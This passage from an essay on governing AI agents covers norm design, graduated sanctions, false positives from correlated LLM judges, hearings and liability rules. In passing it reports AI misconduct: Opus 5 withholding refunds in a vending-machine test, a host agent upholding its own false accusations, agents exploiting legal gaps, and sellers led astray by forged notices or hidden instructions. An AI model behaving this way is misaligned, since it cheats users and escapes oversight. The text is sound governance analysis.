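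Coded rules can also change too fast. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents able to write at superhuman speed could make law unstable. An agent that reads the norms at nine and finishes its job at noon might violate one that took effect at eleven. A notice period longer than the agents' usual tasks would prevent most such cases. The paper also warns that very capable agents might write rules that people and weaker AI systems cannot follow. For example, a duty to answer every complaint within 50 milliseconds would exclude any agent that runs on a slow model, and a rival with a fast one might propose it for that reason.

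The ban on stretching a norm lets the first agent to find each gap escape punishment. If a norm forbids selling water below $2.15, a seller can keep to that limit and add a free snack. A language model acting as judge might well decide that this amounts to a discount, but under a strict reading it should acquit the seller. The company in Wang and colleagues' simulation escaped in this way when it switched to kinds of exploitation that no law covered. The platform can close such a gap for everybody from the next day, and meanwhile the other sellers know what they may do.

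Some norms need words like "reasonable". Australian commentators cited by Blycha and colleagues say that such norms are hard to turn into code and that a person has to decide how they apply.

Enforcing every norm exactly as written can also be too strict. *Superintelligence and Law* suggests that perfect enforcement could obstruct efforts to reform the law. One reason may be that nobody would see what happens when people ignore an outdated rule.

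### Conflicting norms

Boer and Sileno point out that an agent belongs to a single system of norms only in an ideal case. A seller agent may have to follow its operator's instructions, the platform's norms and the law of the buyer's country. Suppose the platform requires it to keep each buyer's address for 90 days in case of a dispute, while a privacy law requires it to delete the address on request. If a buyer asks for deletion after ten days, the agent will violate one of the two norms, whatever the penalties are.

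*Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) uses Hamner Hill's classification of three kinds of conflict between norms. Norms contradict each other when, for instance, one requires what another forbids. They collide when they are logically consistent but interfere with each other, as when an agent is required to bid in an auction but also permitted not to. They compete when they come from different systems, such as a platform's rule and a privacy law.

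Designers can remove many conflicts between norms within one system before any agent starts work. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes deciding in advance which norms to keep, modify or drop, so that agents can spend their resources on their own tasks. The problem is common enough to have its own survey, *Detection and resolution of normative conflicts in multi-agent systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017).

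A set of norms needs a rule for resolving conflicts that nobody foresaw. In an example from *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024), your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook and now says, "Help me cook these vegetables." Her new request should probably override the old one because it is both more recent and more specific. But when a broad new norm conflicts with an old, narrow exception, recency and specificity give different answers, so the set also needs a rule for which takes priority.

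Competing systems often have no common authority to rank their norms, but a platform can at least accept a legal duty as an excuse for breaking its rules.

### One norm written out in full

*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposes dividing a norm into five parts: who it applies to, whether they must or must not do something, what that action is, when or where the norm applies, and what happens if they break it. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) applies this division to a village rule against letting animals trample the irrigation channels. The rule applies to the villagers, forbids the trampling, limits the ban to the channels, and makes the animals' owner pay a fine.

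The table does the same for refunds, which Opus 5 withheld in the vending-machine test. Read downwards, the second column gives the complete norm.

| Part | Text of the norm | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Every seller agent registered on this market | The platform can choose between fining the seller, its supplier and its operator |
| Must or must not | must | The text only describes what sellers usually do, and a seller might be fined for being unusual |
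| What | refund the full price to the buyer | The judge decides afterwards what the seller should have done |
| When | within 24 hours of a complaint, if the machine's log shows a payment but no delivery, | A buyer who received the drink can demand a refund too |
| Or else | or else the referee takes the refund and a fine of twice the price from the seller's deposit. | The judge has to invent a penalty |

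It is easy to overlook that a norm has no stated condition for when it applies. According to the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), such a norm applies "under all conditions". *Governance in Practice* (2026) uses a simplified version of Institutional Grammar to compare the written rules of open-source software projects. A platform could use the full version to reject any draft norm that lacks one of the grammar's parts.

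In 1917, a South African court had to decide whether buying opium was punishable under a new statute that forbade it but left out the penalty contained in an earlier act. The court treated the omission as an oversight and held that buying opium was still punishable. Critics objected that the legislature should correct its own mistakes, because a court that fills the gap has to guess what the legislature wanted.

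A penalty needs more than an "or else" clause to be legitimate. Conway's *Norm Typology and the Study of Commons* lists three further requirements from Ostrom: a prior collective decision on the sanction, another norm that makes somebody responsible for imposing it, and monitoring. The refund norm therefore needs at least two supporting norms. One could require the platform to compare complaints with the delivery log every night, and the other could require the referee to collect the fine within two days of a finding.

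The collective decision may also improve compliance. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by Ostrom and others in which people complied more with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules somebody else imposed.

### Proportion, graduated steps and a way back

A seller caught withholding the refund on a $2.15 bottle loses $6.45, which is the refund plus a $4.30 fine. It gains $2.15 if it isn't caught, so the penalty deters a selfish seller if the referee catches at least one case in three. Permanent exclusion would deter at a lower detection rate, but it would also remove a seller whose payment service had failed once. A seller facing exclusion would also have no reason to pay after the deadline, because its penalty could not get any worse.

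Ostrom (1990) found that communities that managed shared resources well used graduated sanctions, starting with mild ones. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) models this with a counter that tracks each player's defections and makes penalties depend on past behaviour. The counter can fall over time, so a player can recover from a first mistake.

If flags never expire, errors eventually push honest agents to the most severe sanction. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a compliant agent in 5% of rounds, and the third flag means exclusion. A compliant agent then collects its third flag after 60 rounds on average. If only flags from the last ten rounds count, the chance that a compliant agent has at least three at any given time is about 1%. If the monitor catches 90% of violations, an agent that violates the norm every round still reaches three flags in three or four rounds.

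An agent that can change its name can evade graduated sanctions. If the first violation brings only a warning, the agent can commit each new violation under a new name and never receive more than a warning. For mild first sanctions to work, the platform must therefore know which operator is behind each agent.

A sanctioned agent also needs a way to return, because an agent that can never return has nothing more to lose on that platform. Returning must cost less than taking a new identity. If an agent would lose $30 in earnings by serving its probation but could register under another name for $5, it will probably abandon its old name and record.

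### When most of the sanctioned agents are innocent

False positives can outnumber correct findings when violations are rare, as GPT-4's error rates on the household norms implied. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents violate a norm, and the monitor catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of compliant agents. It flags 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 others, so 49 of the 67 flagged agents, or 73%, are innocent.

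A second judge can review the 67 cases before any agent is sanctioned. The benefit depends on whether the second judge's errors are independent of the first's. In the table, every judge has the same error rates as the monitor.

| Second check | Violators sanctioned | Innocent agents sanctioned | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| Independent judge | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Judge that repeats the first verdict half the time and otherwise decides independently | 17 | 26 | 60% |
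| Judge that always repeats the first verdict | 18 | 49 | 73% |

Two judges built on the same language model may be closer to the last two rows of the table than to the second. Johnson points out that copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence. Judges built on different companies' models should share fewer errors, but probably still some, because those models learn from much of the same text. A platform can measure the overlap with test cases whose answers it knows. If two judges each wrongly flag 5% of compliant agents and their errors are independent, both should wrongly flag only one compliant agent in 400. If both wrongly flag one in 40, the second judge catches only half of the first judge's false flags, rather than 95%.

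Judges can also lose their independence if they see each other's verdicts. In Johnson's simulation, a tenth of the agents copied the reviewer with the best reputation whenever they could see its vote. When votes were hidden until the end, 83% of accepted contributions were good, compared with 74% when votes were visible.

The evidence required should depend on what the agent stands to lose. If wrongly excluding an innocent agent is nine times as bad as letting a violator stay, the judge should be at least 90% sure before excluding anyone. In this example, one flag means a 27% chance of guilt, two independent flags mean 87%, and three mean over 99%. One flag could justify a request for an explanation, but exclusion would need three. Requiring three flags instead of one raises the number of violators who escape from two of the 20 to about five.

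False positives also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer protects an agent from the fine. If p is the chance that a violator pays the loss L, q is the chance that a compliant agent pays it, and g is the gain from a violation, the deterrence condition becomes

(p − q) × L ≥ g

In the earlier public goods example, where withholding gained 12 tokens, a fine of 15 and a 90% detection rate were enough to deter it. They are still enough if the monitor also wrongly fines 5% of compliant agents, since withholding then raises an agent's expected fine by 0.85 × 15 = 12.75 tokens. If the monitor wrongly fines 15% of compliant agents, the increase is only 11.25 tokens, and withholding is profitable again. An independent second check lowers the detection rate to 81% but almost eliminates wrongful fines, so the increase is 12.1 tokens, which is just enough to deter withholding.

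### Judges, hearings and false accusations

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists what many lawyers would require before a government imposes a serious loss: an impartial and independent tribunal, a hearing with representation, a chance to question witnesses, and reasons for the decision. For a software agent, a hearing could be an exchange of records. The platform would send the agent and its operator the text and version of the norm, the logged action and the monitor's finding, and allow time for a reply. The operator should get a copy because the session in which the violation occurred may no longer exist.

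A judge should not gain from the verdict. Cloudflare had a commercial interest when it judged Perplexity, and the cheating host in the CoordX experiment upheld all of its own false accusations. Ruan and Zhang propose a separation of powers in which agents write working rules as programs on a public blockchain, other software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. The agents can set budgets and deadlines, but only people can change the rules for evaluating agents.

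Human judges are slow, however. At ten minutes a case, a person would need about eleven hours to review the 67 flagged agents, or about three hours to review the 19 left after an independent second check. *AgentCity* also includes automatic freezes, which stop suspect work if no human responds. If an agent is still causing harm, suspending it before a hearing makes sense, provided the suspension ends if no hearing takes place.

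An appeal should go to reviewers who did not make the original decision. *Deliberative Curation* excludes the original reviewers from a dispute over accepted content and requires a larger panel. If an appeal against a sanction succeeds, the agent should get its fine back and have the violation removed from its record. Otherwise the overturned violation will make the agent's next penalty heavier.

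Appeals and accusations must both carry some burden for the agent that files them, or agents can use them to wear down rivals. Johnson limits how many disputes an agent can file in a given period and lowers its reputation if a dispute fails. Anyone may report urgent matters such as leaked personal data, and if a designated reviewer finds the report credible, the system hides the content at once. If the full review finds the report unfounded, the reporter receives a heavier penalty than for an ordinary failed dispute.

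The size of the penalty for a rejected report determines which agents will report. If an upheld report earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 4, an agent can expect to gain by reporting only when it is more than 80% sure. That threshold may be right for an accusation that could exclude an agent, but it is too strict for a report that only starts an investigation. Heavier penalties for reporters should require evidence that the reporter lied, such as a forged log. Ye and Steinhardt's design that removed an agent after one rejected report also removed honest reporters.

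### Malfunction, conflicting duties and deception

An agent can violate a norm because it is malfunctioning, because it could not obey that norm without breaking another, or because somebody deceived it. If the agent could not avoid a conflict between norms, punishing it cannot deter the violation and penalises it for the rule-writer's mistake. The platform should record such conflicts and repair the norms.

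Violations caused by deception are harder to judge. A rival might send a seller a forged notice that the minimum price no longer applies, or hide instructions in a document that the seller has to read. If deception always excuses the violator, two agents can collude, with a disposable one supplying the lie and the other keeping the profit. Norms should therefore excuse a deceived agent only if it took an available precaution, such as checking the notice against the published norms. The sanction should then fall on the deceiver, and the deceived agent should give up only what it gained.

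*Deliberative Curation* treats malfunction more fully than any other excuse. It tries to distinguish broken agents from hostile ones by the pattern of their errors. Random errors suggest a fault, while a consistent bias related to the quality of the contributions suggests manipulation. An operator can also report that its own agent is broken. Either way, the agent goes into quarantine for a limited time before any ordinary sanction.

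The error pattern could mislead the system about whether an agent is faulty or hostile. A bug that reverses an agent's verdicts would make it approve bad contributions and reject good ones, which looks like deliberate manipulation. A hostile agent could add random mistakes to look broken. The time limit restricts how long such an agent can benefit, and quarantine reduces its influence in the meantime.

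Nobody has shown that this works. Johnson simulated 100 agents, ten of them broken, for 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios. No agent collected enough violations to receive a sanction, and switching sanctions off gave identical results. Johnson suggests that the reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or that the thresholds were too lenient. Johnson did not test the system without quarantine, and acknowledges that its practical effect still needs validation. The paper reports that 3 to 7% of honest and broken agents were wrongly sanctioned, but it also states that no sanctions occurred, so these figures are not evidence of accuracy.

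### Strict liability or fault

Norms can avoid disputes about excuses by imposing strict liability, which means sanctioning an agent or its operator for any violation, whatever the cause. Ethereum applies strict liability when it slashes operators who ran the same keys on two machines by mistake. Norms can instead require fault. Many European legal systems accept the principle of no punishment without fault, which protects people who acted out of necessity or could not have prevented what happened.

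Strict liability is easy to apply and removes any benefit from a fake excuse. It can also make operators careful. Suppose a malfunction causes $50 of harm, and a $3 test lowers the probability of the malfunction from 10% to 2%. If the operator pays for all harm, it expects to lose $5 without the test and $4 with it, including the cost of the test. It will therefore run the test and look for other cheap precautions that no judge has thought of.

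A fault rule can produce the same care if the judge treats running the test as sufficient. The operator then pays $3 for the test instead of an expected $5 in penalties for skipping it. But victims bear the losses from the remaining 2% of accidents. The judge also needs to know which tests are reasonable and whether the operator ran them, often from logs the operator controls.

The case for requiring fault before imposing a sanction is strongest when the operator could not have prevented the violation. If the platform's own payment service fails, fining the sellers will not make them more careful, and it may drive honest ones out of the market. Strict liability also treats a seller whose software crashed like one that decided to keep its customers' money, even though the second is more likely to commit another violation.

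The judge can establish fault without knowing the agent's mental state, by asking whether the operator tested the agent, whether the agent ignored a warning, and whether it repeated the act after a correction. Because the operator holds most of the records on these points, it is reasonable to make the platform prove the violation and the operator prove the excuse.

A norm set can also use strict liability for compensation and require fault for punishment. Under the refund norm, a seller whose payment software crashed would still owe the buyer $2.15, which the referee could take from the seller's deposit. If the seller could show that it had tested the software and reported the crash promptly, it would not pay the $4.30 fine, and the violation would not count towards exclusion.
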